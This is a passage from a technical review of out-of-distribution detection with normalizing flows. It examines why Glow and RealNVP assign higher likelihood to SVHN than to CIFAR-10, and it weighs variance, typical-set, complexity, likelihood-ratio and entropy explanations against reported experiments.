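Stretching increases the training likelihood only up to a point. In the one-weight flow z = ax, increasing a beyond 1/σ lowers the latent term by more than it raises the volume term. A flow therefore becomes sensitive to its input where the training data are tightly packed, which is where a density model should assign high density.

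The reversal also persists when the volume term is capped, according to Nalisnick and colleagues. The published code for Glow caps it by computing each scale with a sigmoid function, whose value is always below 1, so the coupling layers can only shrink space.

A stricter control is a Glow with additive coupling layers that keeps the 1 × 1 convolutions. Its volume term is H × W × Σ log |det Wₖ|, where H and W are the height and width of the layer's input and Wₖ is the weight matrix of the k-th convolution. This term is the same for every image, yet the model still gave SVHN higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, including the CIFAR-10 training images.

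The reversal therefore doesn't need a volume term that varies between images. In the affine Glow, the volume term still supplies SVHN's whole lead, and the control doesn't change that because the constant-volume Glow is a separate model with different weights. In the constant-volume Glow, only the latent term can raise SVHN's likelihood, so the SVHN codes must lie closer to the origin, as Choi and colleagues inferred. SVHN's lead comes from a different term in each model, which suggests that the cause is something the two models share.

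### The second-order analysis

With a constant volume term, the likelihood is simple enough to analyse by hand. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated log p(x) near a point x₀ by a second-order expansion:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀).

Here g is the gradient of log p at x₀ and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. They averaged this expression over SVHN and over CIFAR-10 and subtracted one average from the other, which cancels the constant. If x₀ is the mean of both datasets, the gradient term also averages to zero. This leaves

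SVHN average − CIFAR-10 average ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)],

where Σ is a dataset's covariance matrix and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

The two datasets do not have exactly equal means. Nalisnick and colleagues compared the mean of every pixel value and found that the largest difference was just under 38 grey levels, which they considered close enough.

In a constant-volume flow, only the latent term contributes to H. Two further simplifications reduce the formula to a few numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues treated the covariance matrices as diagonal, which ignores any relation between pixels, and they took the derivatives of f from the weights of the 1 × 1 convolutions alone. The difference between the averages then becomes

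½ [α₁² (61.9 − 49.6) + α₂² (59.2 − 52.7) + α₃² (68.1 − 53.6)].

The first number in each bracket is the variance of one colour channel in CIFAR-10, and the second is the variance of the same channel in SVHN. Both are summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Each α combines the convolution weights for one channel. The brackets come to 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5. Each is multiplied by a squared α, which cannot be negative, so the formula predicts higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights. The sign of the predicted difference would be the same with a Laplace or logistic latent distribution.

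Nalisnick and colleagues summarized this as SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller variance. The formula explains why averaging five models and stopping training early both failed to remove the reversal. It also predicts the order seen with the Glow model trained on ImageNet, since ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest.

Part of this effect is correct behaviour for a density model. In *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior*, de Bruin (2024) trained simple coupling flows on Gaussian data whose true density was known. Shrinking the test data towards the mean raised their true density, and the flow's estimates followed it closely. The flow made serious errors when he shifted the mean of the test data instead. In 20 dimensions, a shift of 0.25 was enough for the flow's log-likelihoods to lie entirely above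 the true ones. The equal-means assumption therefore leaves out the kind of difference for which these flows' estimates were worst.

### Tests of the variance explanation

Greying an image lowers its variance, so the formula predicts the rise in likelihood that Nalisnick and colleagues measured. But greying also makes hidden pixels easier to predict from their neighbours, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

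Adding faint noise can separate the effects of variance and predictability, because it barely changes the variance but makes neighbouring pixels much less predictable. Lu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The variance of SVHN's pixels rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but the noisy images scored lower than CIFAR-10. The paper gives 0.0064 as the variance of the noise, but the change in pixel variance implies that this is its standard deviation, about 1.6 grey levels. SVHN's original score corresponds to prediction errors of roughly 1.3 grey levels, so the added noise is large enough to make the predictions much less accurate.

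Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, found the same with Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. As they increased the standard deviation of the noise added to SVHN images from 0.001 to 0.02, the AUROC rose steadily and was close to 1 from about 0.01 upwards.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a second-order expansion is too coarse for real images, but the two simplifications may cause more error than the expansion. Suppose the training images have two pixels, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.95 between them. A constant-volume flow can model them exactly with z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = (x₂ − 0.95x₁)/0.312. For unfamiliar images whose two pixels are independent and each have variance 0.5, the variance formula predicts a higher likelihood, but their average log-likelihood is 4.1 nats lower, because z₂² averages 9.8 instead of 1. The second-order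 expansion is exact here because log p(x) is quadratic, so the error comes from ignoring the correlation between the pixels.

Taking the derivatives from the convolutions alone has the same consequence. It treats each coupling layer's shift t as a constant, although t depends on the visible pixels and the layer uses it to predict the hidden ones. If t were constant, maximum likelihood would set each α² to one over the average pixel variance of its channel. SVHN's lead would then be 267 nats, or 0.125 bits per dimension, about 12% of its lead in the affine Glow.

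The expansion is also accurate only near x₀, and images in both datasets are often far from the mean image. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the final formula does not apply to affine models such as those Choi and colleagues used.

### The Gaussian shell

A Gaussian's density is highest at its mean, but in high dimensions almost no samples fall near it. The squared length of a standard Gaussian sample with 3,072 entries averages 3,072, so a typical sample lies about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin. More than 99.9% of samples have a length between 53 and 58, although the log-density at the origin is about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample. This thin shell is the Gaussian's typical set. More generally, a distribution's typical set consists of samples whose negative log-density is close to its average value, the entropy.

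Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 that images, too, can have high density under a model but lie outside its typical set. The Glow trained on FashionMNIST gives an all-black picture the highest likelihood of any input they tried, but it never generates one. If SVHN images also lie outside the typical set of the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, that model can give them high likelihood without house numbers appearing among its samples.

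This reasoning led them to the typicality test, which flags batches whose average log-likelihood is too far above or below the training average. To set the threshold, they repeatedly drew batches from held-out in-distribution images and chose a distance from the training average that 99% of those batches did not exceed.

For comparison, they ran a radius test based on an idea from Choi and colleagues. This test ignores the volume term and measures only how far the code's length is from √D. The table gives the share of batches that each test flagged as OOD, using Glow.

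| Trained on | Tested against | Images per batch | Typicality test | Radius test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2 | 42% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10 | 100% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 25 | 100% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 2 | 64% | 87% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 25 | 100% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 2 | 8% | 96% |

The radius test does poorly on the two classic reversals, and Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the typicality test benefits from the volume term. This fits the split of the likelihood, since SVHN stands out in the volume term but hardly at all in the latent term. The radius test does better on NotMNIST and ImageNet, whose latent codes evidently leave the shell.

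*Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) evaluated the radius test on single images. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test's AUROC against SVHN was 0.479, slightly worse than guessing. Code lengths for both datasets were concentrated around 55.4, so the length gives almost no information about which dataset an image came from. Against CelebA, the AUROC was 0.895.

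Even a code of the right length can be very unlike a Gaussian sample. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*, give the example of a five-dimensional code (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0). Its length is √5, as expected of a typical sample, but all of it comes from one entry. The radius test cannot detect such patterns because it reduces a code's 3,072 numbers to its length.

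Zhang and colleagues reject the typical-set explanation and attribute the reversal to errors in the model's density. They prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance results without assumptions about the unfamiliar data. The typical set also doesn't explain why a flow trained on photographs gives images of house numbers a high density.

### Images of controlled complexity

Osada and colleagues investigated image complexity as a possible cause, measuring it by compressing each image with JPEG2000. They used two sets of test images. The first was noise averaged over blocks of different sizes, as in the earlier experiment by Serrà and colleagues. The second was 1,024 CIFAR-10 test photographs, which they made simpler by averaging over blocks or more complex by adding up to 32 small patches of weak noise.

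They scored these images with five flows trained on CIFAR-10, which differ in how freely their volume term can vary:

- Glow has affine coupling layers, and its volume term can vary widely.
- iResNet and ResFlow are built from residual networks, which add a correction to their input, and they limit how strongly the network can stretch space.
- The constant-volume Glow has the same volume term for every image.
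- IDF, a flow for integers, has a volume term of 0 and a latent distribution over integers instead of a Gaussian.

In all five flows, and for both sets of images, the codes grew shorter as the images became simpler, so the latent term rose. The volume term also rose in Glow, iResNet and ResFlow. The latent term changed least with image complexity in Glow and most in the constant-volume Glow and IDF.

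This need not conflict with the split for SVHN, which is simpler than CIFAR-10 but scores slightly lower on the latent term. Osada and colleagues altered the same photographs step by step, while SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in much more than complexity.

### A detector with two variables

Because the latent term and complexity carry different information, Osada and colleagues combined them. They computed both for 1,024 training images and fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the resulting points. They classified a test image as OOD if the mixture gave its point a low density. They left out the volume term because it depends on the architecture and takes a lot of computation for iResNet and ResFlow.

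The table gives AUROCs for flows trained on CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, and the last row is for noise averaged over blocks of 4 × 4 pixels.

| Tested against | Radius test, Glow | Two variables, Glow | Two variables, ResFlow | Two variables, iResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.479 | 0.915 | 0.935 | 0.875 |
| CelebA | 0.895 | 0.832 | 0.999 | 0.623 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.846 | 0.886 | 0.935 | 0.620 |
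| Averaged noise | 0.369 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.108 |

Complexity alone cannot separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and the latent term alone cannot separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN. Combining them worked on every test set with Glow, including three sets of indoor and outdoor scenes, but was less reliable with the other flows. iResNet failed badly on the averaged noise, and a ResFlow trained on SVHN scored below 0.6 against photographs of towers. For comparison, the compression-corrected likelihood of Serrà and colleagues reached 0.941 on SVHN but only 0.528 on CelebA.

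The experiment also adds to the dispute over WAIC, a score based on several models. Osada and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.748 for it on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, whereas Choi and colleagues reported 1.00 and a later attempt resulted in 0.143. The five models Osada and colleagues used differed, as one was a constant-volume Glow and another was trained on images with added noise.

The results on grey images need some caution because, for flows trained on FashionMNIST, the published table has the same figures for MNIST and NotMNIST with every method. One column is probably a copying error. The table gives the radius test an AUROC of 0.991 against MNIST, where Nalisnick and colleagues had flagged no batches.

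Osada and colleagues also applied the detector to PixelCNN++, using the total likelihood because that model has no separate volume term. The AUROC was 0.953 against SVHN and 0.757 against CelebA. They take the detector's success as support for their explanation of the reversal. But the detector needs only two informative numbers, so it would work just as well if the explanation were wrong.

### Do dense latent regions attract simple images?

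The explanation is that a flow pulls the codes of simple images towards the densest part of the latent distribution, which for a Gaussian is the origin. Osada and colleagues express this as an inequality:

(ε²/L²) (1 − P(B)) ≤ C₁ exp(C(x)).

C(x) is the complexity of image x, B is a ball of radius ε around its code z, and P(B) is the probability of that ball. L is the largest factor by which f stretches distances in a small region around z, and C₁ is a constant. When x is simple, the right side is small, so either P(B) must be large, which they take to mean that z lies in a dense region, or L must be large, which allows a larger volume term.

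The argument for the inequality mixes proof, assumption and measurement:

1. They prove that the chance of a code from the small region lying farther than ε from z is at most L²/ε² times the average squared distance between the decoded images and x.
2. They prove that this average distance grows exponentially with the entropy of the decoded images, but only if those images follow a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction.
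3. They assume that images decoded from neighbouring codes are about equally complex, which lets them replace the entropy with the compressed length of x.
4. To avoid the Gaussian condition, they measured the distances directly. They took six noise images of different complexity, decoded 1,024 codes close to each one, and found that the logarithm of the average squared distance rose roughly in a straight line with complexity.

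The measurement in the last step concerns the volume term. If small changes to the code of a simple image hardly change the decoded image, then f stretches space strongly around that image, which gives the image a high volume term. The six images were all noise, so it is unclear how well the straight line would fit photographs.

Getting from the inequality to the attraction is harder. In the first step, the probability refers to codes drawn from a small region around z, and it does not depend on how dense that region is compared with the rest of the latent space. Osada and colleagues later read it as the probability of the ball under the whole latent distribution. In 3,072 dimensions, even a ball of radius 1 around the origin has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ under a standard Gaussian, so 1 − P(B) is practically 1 everywhere and gives no reason to favour one place over another. A large L would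 also satisfy the inequality without any change in P(B).

The reversal cannot depend on a dense latent region, because the flow can be changed to have none without changing any image's likelihood. Applying the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function to every entry of z maps each entry to a number between 0 and 1. The latent distribution becomes uniform, so it has no dense region and the latent term is 0 for every image. The log-determinant of the added step is the sum of the log-densities of the entries of z, which equals the old latent term. Every image therefore keeps its likelihood, and training would follow the same path because the objective is the same function of the weights.

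The results for the constant-volume flows are consistent with the hypothesis, but they would be consistent with any explanation in which simple images score higher. When the volume term is fixed, a higher likelihood must come from the latent term, which for a Gaussian means a latent code with a smaller norm. The order of the five flows follows for the same reason, because a flow that can vary its volume term less must get more of the likelihood difference from its latent term.

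Osada and colleagues argue that the SVHN codes lie on the shell by coincidence. In their view, unfamiliar images would naturally land outside the shell, but SVHN's simplicity pulls its codes inwards onto it. No experiment measures where the codes would lie without this pull.

A coupling layer gains volume by raising its scale where it predicts accurately, which can explain without coincidence why house numbers and photographs have codes of similar length. If the st-networks raise their scales to match the smaller prediction errors on house numbers, the scaled errors are about the same size as for photographs, and the codes have a length near 55.4. In a constant-volume flow, where the scales cannot adapt, halving every error would shorten the code to 27.7. Osada and colleagues found that the codes of the simplest images, averaged over blocks of 16 or 32 pixels, fell inside Glow's shell, closer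 to the origin, as would happen once the scales could rise no further.

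## What the latent code and the scales of a flow contain

One can examine the individual entries of a latent code as well as its length. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the squeezes to display whole codes as pictures, as they had done for the scales and predictions of the coupling layers.

### Edges in the latent code

For a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST, the codes of both clothing and MNIST digits looked like noise, although the digit's outline was still recognizable. Part of this noise comes from dequantization, so Kirichenko and colleagues encoded each image 40 times with newly drawn dequantization noise and averaged the codes. The edges of the original image then stood out, and a Glow gave similar results. For a RealNVP trained on CelebA, the number was recognizable in the code of a house-number image, and the code of a celebrity portrait showed some of its edges.

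A coupling layer's output is a scaled prediction error, which may explain why edges survive averaging. In a flat region, the layer can predict a pixel almost perfectly from its neighbours, so the error is mostly dequantization noise, and averaging 40 draws shrinks independent noise about sixfold. At an edge, the error is similar in every draw, so averaging does not remove it.

An invertible map loses no information, so every code contains the whole image. The pictures show that each entry mostly describes the pixels around its own position, and nothing in the pictures resembles a summary such as "this is a shoe".

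A visible outline also means that neighbouring entries are related, whereas the entries of a Gaussian sample are independent. Shuffling the entries at random would erase the outline but leave log p(z) unchanged, so the likelihood does not reflect this sign that an image is unfamiliar. In 2020, Yufeng Zhang and others proposed a test that uses correlations within the codes to detect unfamiliar batches, and Kirichenko and colleagues think their own pictures explain where those correlations come from.

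*The Coupling Within* (2026) reports that, in a flow for 64 × 64 ImageNet images with added noise, two different images with the same noise had closer codes than one image with two different draws of noise. The noise therefore affected the codes more than the image did. Bomatter and colleagues found that patches of constant background remain visible in the codes of their continuous flow, even for some in-distribution images.

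### Replacing part of a code

Because a code lines up spatially with its image, one can change the code of a single region. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with a RealNVP trained on CelebA at 32 × 32. They computed the codes of images from CelebA, SVHN and CIFAR-10. In each code, they replaced the 300 of 3,072 entries that belong to a central 10 × 10 square with fresh draws from the standard Gaussian, then ran the flow backwards.

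The images were almost unchanged outside the square. Inside it, the flow produced a face that partly matched the surrounding background, even when that background came from a photograph of a house number.

So the flow has learned something about faces and where they belong in a picture. A model that had learned only that neighbouring pixels are similar would have filled the square with smooth texture. Yet RealNVPs trained on CelebA give SVHN the higher likelihood in about 94% of pairs. The two results are compatible if content accounts for only a small part of the likelihood, as the NeurIPS reviewer estimated. The experiment produced a handful of pictures and no likelihoods, so it doesn't measure how small that part is.

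### Batch normalization

RealNVP assigns lower likelihood to unfamiliar images when the batch normalization in its st-networks uses the statistics of the current batch, which offers another view of what the codes contain. The table gives the bits per dimension that *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) reports for RealNVP with each kind of statistics.

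| Trained on | Scored images | Stored statistics | Statistics of the current batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.74 | 9.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.44 | 11.10 |

With batch statistics, both unfamiliar sets score worse than the 8 bits of a model that treats all images as equally probable.

When Kirichenko and colleagues switched their FashionMNIST flow to batch statistics, the code of a handwritten 7 clearly showed the digit, while the code of a clothing image showed no structure. A plausible explanation is that digits or house numbers produce unusual activations inside the st-networks, and normalizing these by their own batch stretches them to the range typical of the training images. The later layers would then receive distorted inputs and predict the hidden pixels badly, which leaves more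 of the picture in the code and lowers the latent term.

If the scales stayed the same, typical errors on house numbers would only have to grow from about 1.3 to about 4.7 grey levels to raise the score to 11.10.

Song and colleagues use a single coupling layer acting on two values as an example. In the training data, the first value is always close to −1 or 1 and the second is 0. The layer normalizes the first value, multiplies it by a learned factor γ and adds it to the second. Unfamiliar data have a first value spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Their average log-likelihood falls from −1.92 nats with stored statistics to −2.38 with batch statistics, because normalizing with batch statistics spreads them out. However, the calculation assumes γ = 1. The layer preserves volume, so maximum-likelihood training would give γ = 0, and the effect would vanish. Even with γ = 1, the training data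 average −2.84, so the unfamiliar data have the higher likelihood with either kind of statistics.

With batch statistics, an image's score is no longer a likelihood of that image alone, because it depends on the other images in the batch. Song and colleagues used this dependence to detect unfamiliar images. They scored each test image in a batch with 10% test images and again in one with 90%, with training images as the rest, and measured the change in its score. For RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.07 to 1.00 against SVHN and from 0.51 to 0.98 against ImageNet. For RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST, it raised the AUROC from 0.47 to 1.00 against the Japanese characters of KMNIST. The method remained effective when test images made up at most 15% of a batch.

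The test requires all the images in a batch to come from one source. Kirichenko and colleagues object that in most applications, inputs do not arrive in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar. The test also needs a model with batch normalization, whereas Glow uses actnorm.

### Domain prior and model bias

Schirrmeister and colleagues attribute the reversal to the combination of a domain prior and a model bias. The domain prior is the set of low-level regularities that all natural images share, such as smooth patches. The model bias is the tendency of a convolutional network to learn those regularities, which then dominate the likelihood. If familiar and unfamiliar images differ mainly in the objects they show, their likelihoods therefore differ little.

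To examine the domain prior, they trained separate Glows with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a random million images from 80 Million Tiny Images. For every pair of models, the likelihoods assigned to the same images had a Spearman correlation above 0.96.

The scores were also close. On CIFAR-10, the Glow trained on the web pictures reached 3.41 bits per dimension and one trained on CIFAR-10 reached 3.40, a difference of about 31 bits out of 10,400 per image. On CIFAR-100, the web-trained Glow and one trained on CIFAR-100 both reached 3.43. Removing the CIFAR images from the web collection made no substantial difference. The gap was larger on SVHN, where a Glow trained on SVHN reached 2.07 and the web-trained one 2.34, so house numbers have some structure that natural images in general do not share.

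Evidence for model bias comes from keeping the training data fixed and changing the architecture. The main example is the fully connected Glow mentioned earlier, which separated FashionMNIST from MNIST much better than the convolutional one. It was also a smaller network, with 8 steps per scale instead of 32, and it used untrained random projections. On colour images the architecture mattered less. A fully connected Glow trained on CIFAR-10 still correlated at 0.86 to 0.90 with convolutional Glows, including one trained on SVHN. The domain prior evidently survives much of this change when the images are natural photographs.

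### Early and late scales

Glow's multi-scale layout makes it possible to ask where in the flow the low-level information sits. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the first scale works on a 16 × 16 grid and sends 1,536 values to the code. The second works on an 8 × 8 grid and sends 768, and the last works on a 4 × 4 grid and sends the remaining 768. The log-likelihood splits into one contribution per scale:

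log p(x) = c₁(x) + c₂(x) + c₃(x).

Each cᵢ is the Gaussian log-density of the values that leave at scale i, plus the log-determinant of that scale's layers, so c₃ is the log-density of the 768 numbers that reach the last scale. The standard Glow conditions the Gaussian for each early part of the code on the values passed to the next scale. Schirrmeister and colleagues used a standard Gaussian throughout, which did not noticeably change the fit.

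They then combined the last-scale code of one image with the earlier codes of another, using a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number, and ran the flow backwards. In their examples, the last-scale code alone determined which object appeared. In a second experiment, they fixed an image's last-scale code and changed the other codes to maximize log p(x). The overall shape remained but the fine detail blurred away, which shows that the flow assigns higher likelihood to smoother images.

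The contributions from the first two scales vary over a much wider range than the last scale's, so they dominate the total. They also hardly depend on the training set. Between Glows trained on different image sets, the full likelihoods had an average correlation of 0.99, and the last-scale contributions only 0.26. The flows therefore learned different things at the last scale. The table gives AUROCs for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, with either the full log-likelihood or one scale's contribution as the score. LSUN consists of photographs of scenes.

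| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log-likelihood | 0.088 | 0.517 | 0.693 |
| First scale (16 × 16) | 0.070 | 0.507 | 0.703 |
| Second scale (8 × 8) | 0.135 | 0.535 | 0.565 |
| Last scale (4 × 4) | 0.929 | 0.600 | 0.828 |

Discarding three quarters of the code reverses the ranking of SVHN, without retraining or using any unfamiliar images. This is strong evidence that the flow contains information that could separate the two sets, but that the early scales outweigh it in the likelihood.

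This is weaker evidence that the information concerns objects. CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 mainly in its object classes, and the last scale reaches only 0.600 on that pair. House numbers also differ from photographs in coarse layout and colour, which a 4 × 4 grid can capture. Schirrmeister and colleagues also searched 120,000 web pictures for the highest-scoring ones under the CIFAR-10 Glow. Images of a single colour ranked highest by full likelihood, while the top pictures by the last scale were more varied but hard to interpret.

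The last scale helps less when the sets differ in something other than objects. In a test on brain scans, one type of magnetic resonance image was the familiar set and three other types were unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.533 for the full likelihood and 0.592 for the last scale.

### Cancelling what two models share

If most of the likelihood comes from features that any image model learns, one can remove them by subtracting the log-likelihood of a second model. The score is then

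log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the second model. Any part of the log-likelihood that the two models have in common cancels. The score also supplies the piece that Li and colleagues say a model of the training data lacks, since p₀ stands in for the density of images from elsewhere.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide an image into background and semantic parts and assume they are independent. Their p₀ is a background model with the same architecture as the first model, but trained on damaged copies of the training images. Each pixel value in these copies has a probability, usually 0.1 to 0.2, of being replaced by another value chosen at random. This should destroy the objects and leave the background statistics. If both models fit the background equally well, only the semantic part remains in the ratio.

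"Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection" tests a likelihood ratio on PixelCNN++, which gives a log-likelihood for every pixel. The ratio divides the model's likelihood by that of a second model trained on randomly perturbed images. In images of both clothing and digits, background pixels contributed most to the likelihood, which had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels in an image. The object itself contributed most to the ratio. Using the ratio instead of the likelihood raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

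The gains depend on careful tuning. Ren and colleagues chose the damage rate and a penalty on the weights using a different unfamiliar set, NotMNIST in the first case and grey versions of CIFAR-10 in the second. Without the weight penalty, the FashionMNIST result was 0.973 with a standard error of 0.031 over ten runs. This implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 between single runs, so some background models must have worked much worse than others.

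Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the background model with a Glow trained on the web pictures. They started the CIFAR-10 Glow from this general model and trained it further on CIFAR-10, which improved its score there from 3.41 to 3.36 bits per dimension. That is a difference of about 154 bits out of 10,300 per image, and the ratio depends entirely on differences of this size. The AUROC rose from 0.088 to 0.939 against SVHN, from 0.693 to 0.892 against LSUN, and from 0.517 to 0.668 against CIFAR-100. On the brain scans, the ratio to the web model gave an AUROC of 0.683, and the ratio to a Glow trained on all four scan types gave 0.783.

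The cancellation works only if the two models have similar biases. When Schirrmeister and colleagues subtracted the log-likelihood of a PixelCNN++ trained on the web pictures from that of the CIFAR-10 Glow, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.166. The PixelCNN++ fit photographs much better than the Glow did, but its advantage on house numbers was smaller, so the subtraction lowered the photographs' scores more. A PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 was less sensitive to the choice of general model, reaching 0.948 with the general Glow and 0.944 with the general PixelCNN++.

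In a further experiment, the CIFAR-10 Glow was trained with an added loss that pushed its likelihood for web pictures below the general model's. The full likelihood then reached an AUROC of 0.955 against SVHN, and the ratio reached 0.986. Like the negative training results, these show what a flow can represent, but not what ordinary training produces. An ordinary classifier trained to separate CIFAR-10 from the web pictures, without a density model, reached 0.93 against SVHN and 0.89 against CIFAR-100. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the extra images rather than from what the flow had already learned.

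### Weaker replications

Osada and colleagues tried both ratios with Glow on their own test sets and got lower AUROCs. They used a fixed damage rate of 0.15 for the background model and trained the general model on TinyImageNet instead of the web pictures. The table compares AUROCs in both directions.

| Ratio | Second model trained on | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
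| Ren and colleagues, PixelCNN++ | damaged training images | 0.931 | – |
| Osada and colleagues, Glow | damaged training images | 0.542 | 0.015 |
| Schirrmeister and colleagues, Glow | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.939 | 1.000 |
| Osada and colleagues, Glow | TinyImageNet | 0.751 | 0.950 |

The background ratio did little better than guessing on the pair it was meant to fix. On averaged noise it failed almost completely, with an AUROC of 0.065 for blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. The general ratio's AUROC stayed above 0.6 on every test set, although its 0.814 against TinyImageNet overstates its performance because the second model was trained on that dataset. Osada and colleagues suggest that the general ratio works because image complexity shifts both likelihoods in the same way, so its effect cancels.

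Several differences could account for the gap. Ren and colleagues used a different kind of model and tuned the damage rate. Schirrmeister and colleagues started training one Glow from the other's weights, which keeps the two models similar. When they trained the CIFAR-10 Glow from scratch instead, the ratio separated the sets less well.

In the last column, subtracting the background model caused a separate problem. Plain likelihood under a Glow trained on SVHN already ranks house numbers above CIFAR-10 photographs about 99% of the time, and the subtraction reversed that ranking almost completely. Schirrmeister and colleagues had criticized Ren and colleagues for testing only pairs of image sets on which plain likelihood fails.

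## The part played by the images' own entropy

Subtracting a second model's log-likelihood removes whatever the two models' log-likelihoods have in common. Part of this may come from the images rather than the models, because some image sets are easier to predict than others. If so, even a flow with no preference for generic features might assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to photographs.

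Entropy measures how unpredictable a set of images is. It is the average of −log p(x) over samples from a distribution, where p is the distribution's own density. No model can have a lower average negative log-likelihood on those samples. Measured in bits, the entropy is the shortest average length a lossless code could compress them to.

### The entropy identity

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split a model's average log-likelihood into a part that depends on the model and a part that doesn't. Let P be the distribution of familiar images and H(P) its entropy. The model's log-density at an image equals the true log-density plus the log of the ratio between the model's density and the true one. Over images from P, the first part averages −H(P) and the second averages minus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

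average of log p(x) over P = −KL(P‖model) − H(P).

The same split holds for the distribution Q of unfamiliar images. Subtracting one average from the other gives

average over P − average over Q = KL(Q‖model) − KL(P‖model) + H(Q) − H(P).

Training makes KL(P‖model) small, but it uses no data from Q and cannot change the entropy of P or Q. If Q has much less entropy than P, the gap can be negative even when the model fits P perfectly.

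Suppose P is a standard Gaussian, Q is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the model equals P. In nats per dimension:

- KL(Q‖model) = log 2 + ½ × 0.25 − ½ = 0.318
- KL(P‖model) = 0
- H(Q) − H(P) = log 0.5 = −0.693

The gap is 0.318 − 0 − 0.693 = −0.375, so the perfect model gives Q's samples higher density on average. In one dimension, a sample from Q has higher density than a sample from P about 70% of the time. With ten independent dimensions, this rises to 98%.

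Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to turn these averages into probabilities. If the unfamiliar images score μ higher on average, and σ² is the variance of the difference in score between two randomly drawn images, one from each set, then the unfamiliar image scores higher with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². For the Gaussian example in 3,072 dimensions, this is at least 99.88%. The guarantee is weaker for real image sets because photographs differ widely in complexity, which makes σ large.

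The perfect model still contains enough information to separate the two Gaussians, and only the rule that low density means unfamiliar fails. In 3,072 dimensions, samples from Q lie about 27.7 from the origin and samples from P about 55.4, so the two sets of distances never overlap in practice.

### A rough split for real images

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two kinds of term on images, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They can be roughly estimated from the scores of the Glows that Nalisnick and colleagues trained in 2018. A flow's average score on test images, in bits per dimension, is the entropy of those images plus a KL divergence. On SVHN's house numbers, the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.332 worse than the one trained on SVHN, and this gap is its extra KL divergence. If each Glow has about the same KL divergence on its own image set, that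 amount cancels in the identity.

| Trained on | Tested against | KL terms | Entropy terms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | +0.332 | −1.407 | −1.075 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | +0.571 | −1.696 | −1.125 |

By this estimate, the entropy difference is three to four times as large as the KL difference and has the opposite sign. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the entropy difference changes sign and adds to the KL difference, which fits the AUROC of 0.991 in that direction.

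The identity also implies that the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues misses an unfamiliar set whose entropy and KL divergence happen to add up to about the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. CIFAR images may be such a case for a Glow trained on CelebA, which gave them almost exactly the same likelihoods as faces.

### Correcting the likelihood by compressed length

Entropy is defined for a distribution rather than a single image, so Serrà and colleagues used an image's compressed length as a practical substitute. They scored twelve image sets with models trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the log-likelihoods with the images' compressed lengths under PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF. The Pearson correlation, which is −1 for a perfect decreasing linear relationship, was between −0.90 and −0.94 for Glow and between −0.94 and −0.96 for PixelCNN++. For models trained on FashionMNIST,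 it was between −0.75 and −0.78. The twelve sets include noise and single-colour images, whose extreme values strengthen a correlation.

Ranking images by compressed length alone gave an AUROC of 0.077 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.083 for Glow's likelihood. A general-purpose compressor with no training therefore reproduces the reversal on this pair. Compressed length did worse than Glow against CelebA (0.414 versus 0.621) and photographs of traffic signs (0.356 versus 0.609), so Glow had evidently learned something about CIFAR-10 that the compressor lacks.

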